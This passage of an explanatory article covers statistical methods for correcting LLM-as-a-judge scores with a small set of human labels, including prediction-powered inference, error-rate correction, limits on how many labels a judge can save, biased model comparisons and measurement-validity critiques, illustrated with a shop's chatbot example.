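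The uncertainty depends on how often they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of the 200 replies. The judge must have passed 20 that the staff failed and failed 10 that the staff passed, since it passed 10 more overall. The average squared difference is 30/200 = 0.15, so the variance of the differences is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The standard error of the estimate is then:

√(0.70 × 0.30/5,000 + 0.1475/200) ≈ 0.028

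With the judge, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The human labels alone give 128/200 = 64%, with a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/200), or 3.4 points. The shop would need about 296 human labels to reach 2.8 points without a judge, so adding the judge reduces the standard error as much as about 96 more human labels would.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled replies. Having the judge grade a million replies instead of 5,000 would reduce the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.7 points.

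A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. If the staff and the judge had disagreed on 50 replies instead of 30, the standard error would have been 3.6 points. Later versions of the method therefore multiply the judge's verdicts by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, even with a biased judge, and that a suitable weight guarantees a variance no higher than with human labels alone. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, which leaves just the human labels. For the shop, the best weight is about 0.67.

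The table compares the methods on the same data. Measured against the 200 labels, the judge's sensitivity is 118/128 = 0.92 and its specificity is 52/72 = 0.72.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (points) | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70.0% | 0.6 | Not comparable, because the judge is biased |
| 200 human labels alone | 64.0% | 3.4 | 200 |
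| Error-rate correction | 65.6% | 3.8 | 156 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 65.0% | 2.8 | 296 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.67 | 64.7% | 2.6 | 351 |

The judge's own figure has the smallest standard error, but that error reflects only the sampling of 5,000 replies and leaves out the judge's mistakes. The error-rate correction gives a less precise estimate here than using the human labels alone. This fits a proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that, with large samples, the prediction-powered estimate has lower variance than the error-rate correction.

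An advantage of the error-rate correction is that the labelled replies don't need to contain the same share of good ones as the rest. Suppose the shop's labels come from a bad week in which only 40% of replies were good, and the judge has the rates from the first example, 0.95 and 0.80. The judge would have passed 50% of that week's replies, 10 points too many. Subtracting those 10 points from this week's 70% gives 60%, but the true figure is 66.7%. The error-rate correction still gives 66.7%, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

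### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any such method could save. They prove that the best possible gain depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many outputs the judge grades, *n* human labels can be worth at most:

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

Their main result is that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model it grades is at its task. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, so an evaluator who would have needed 1,000 still needs at least 500.

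A judge can agree with people often and still add little information. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time. A judge that passes every reply is also right 90% of the time but provides no information. A more useful judge with the same accuracy might, out of 1,000 replies, fail all 100 bad ones and wrongly fail 100 good ones. Its squared correlation with the human labels, *ρ*², is 0.44, so adding its verdicts to 200 human labels gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 360 human labels.

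The proof assumes that each verdict is pass or fail, that the labelled outputs are a random sample, that the estimate must be unbiased, and that the judge is right at least half the time. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, the judge may be more accurate than the model, which would raise the limit. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of the labels by up to four.

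When Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped a little. Sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely raised the savings above the limit for the strongest models.

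Judges have improved a lot, but so have the models they grade, and the proof depends only on how the two compare. The limit doesn't apply to the shop's judge, because it agreed with the staff on 85% of replies while the chatbot was right on only about 65%. Even so, the judge's *ρ*² is 0.45, so with its help the 200 human labels could never be worth more than about 360 human labels.

### Comparing models with the same labels

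An evaluator comparing several models could save more by estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen if the judge's accuracy differs between models.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The answers were already known, so Fiedler could check each method. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals.

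| Method | Mathematics (points) | Biology (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error-rate correction, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

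Gemma was better in biology, but the judge's scores put it well behind Qwen. Correcting the scores with error rates shared by both models more than doubled the mistake, and nothing in the interval indicated a problem. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so a single pair of error rates couldn't describe both. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval missed the true value.

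Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can rule out sharing labels, but passing it doesn't make sharing safe. It would have given a clear warning in biology, but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still found a significant lead for Qwen in mathematics, even though the models were practically tied.

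The check requires labels for each model, which uses up much of the saving expected from sharing. The check makes more sense for an evaluator who expects to compare the same models many times.

### Choosing the labelled sample and reporting the result

Both corrections fail if the labelled replies aren't representative of the replies the shop wants to score. The shop should have a script pick them at random from the same chatbot, period and mix of customers. If staff labelled only replies that led to complaints, the sample would include unusually many bad replies that the judge passed. The measured difference between the staff and the judge would then be too large, and the corrected score too low.

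If the shop changes the judge or its prompt, it has to run the new judge on the 200 replies that the staff have already labelled and recalculate the correction. This requires no new human labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that a change of judge was likely to shift absolute scores more than the results of direct comparisons.

Evaluating a new version of the chatbot costs more, because prediction-powered inference needs human labels for the new version's own replies. The old labels show how the judge handled the old version's mistakes. If the new version makes different mistakes, such as confident answers that leave something out, the judge may miss more of them.

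These corrections are still unusual. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on informal fixes such as querying the judge with several prompts. It proposes including the judge's error rates in the estimate and optionally letting them vary by type of output.

Fiedler's reporting checklist would show readers which approach an evaluator took. It includes the correction method, the number of labels and whether models share them, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and what the confidence interval covers. For comparisons, it adds the difference in J. The shop could report that an estimated 65% of replies are acceptable, with a 95% confidence interval from 59.5% to 70.5%. It would add that the estimate comes from prediction-powered inference, using 200 labeled replies from the current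 chatbot and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.72. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better number.

### Whether the judge measures the right thing

All these methods treat human labels as the standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this standard is often too weak to support the use of model judges. They apply measurement theory, which social scientists use to test whether a score measures the intended concept. They question four common assumptions about model judges: that they can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale and that they are cheap.

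The main evidence for the first assumption is usually a correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. Measurement theorists call this *convergent validity*, and it is weak evidence unless the human scores are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of 20 years of human evaluation of generated text, which found that researchers often defined their criteria differently or not at all.

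They use fluency on SummEval to illustrate the problem. The original annotators looked at five summaries together and rated, from 1 to 5, whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. In later studies that tested judges on the same data, one prompt used a scale from 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice. Another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no definition and asked which of two summaries was more fluent. A judge's high correlation with the human ratings is hard to interpret if the judge and the annotators had different instructions.

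A model judge may also not follow its instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored by a different definition of a criterion than the one they were given, and conflated separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. If the shop's judge gives friendly replies higher marks for accuracy, its accuracy score partly measures friendliness.

Research on replacement and correction answers part of this critique. The two annotator tests check the judge on one task instead of relying on a general claim that judges correlate with people, and they require evidence that the people agree with each other. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the judge to apply the criterion correctly. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the predictive model, so a judge that scores friendliness as accuracy makes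 the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

However, the estimate approaches the score that the annotators would have given if they had rated every output. If they rated the wrong thing, the correction moves the judge's score towards a measure of that thing. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human evaluation is the ground truth, and they leave disagreement between people to future work. Dorner and colleagues add that poorly instructed crowd workers are also biased evaluators, and that their labels need the same kind of correction against better labels.

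The critique is therefore strongest for loosely defined qualities such as fluency or helpfulness, where no better label may exist. It is weaker when a written policy can settle a disputed label. Chehbouni and colleagues call for clearer standards for using model judges rather than rejecting them. The shop can start by writing down what "polite" means and giving the staff and the judge the same definition, scale and examples.
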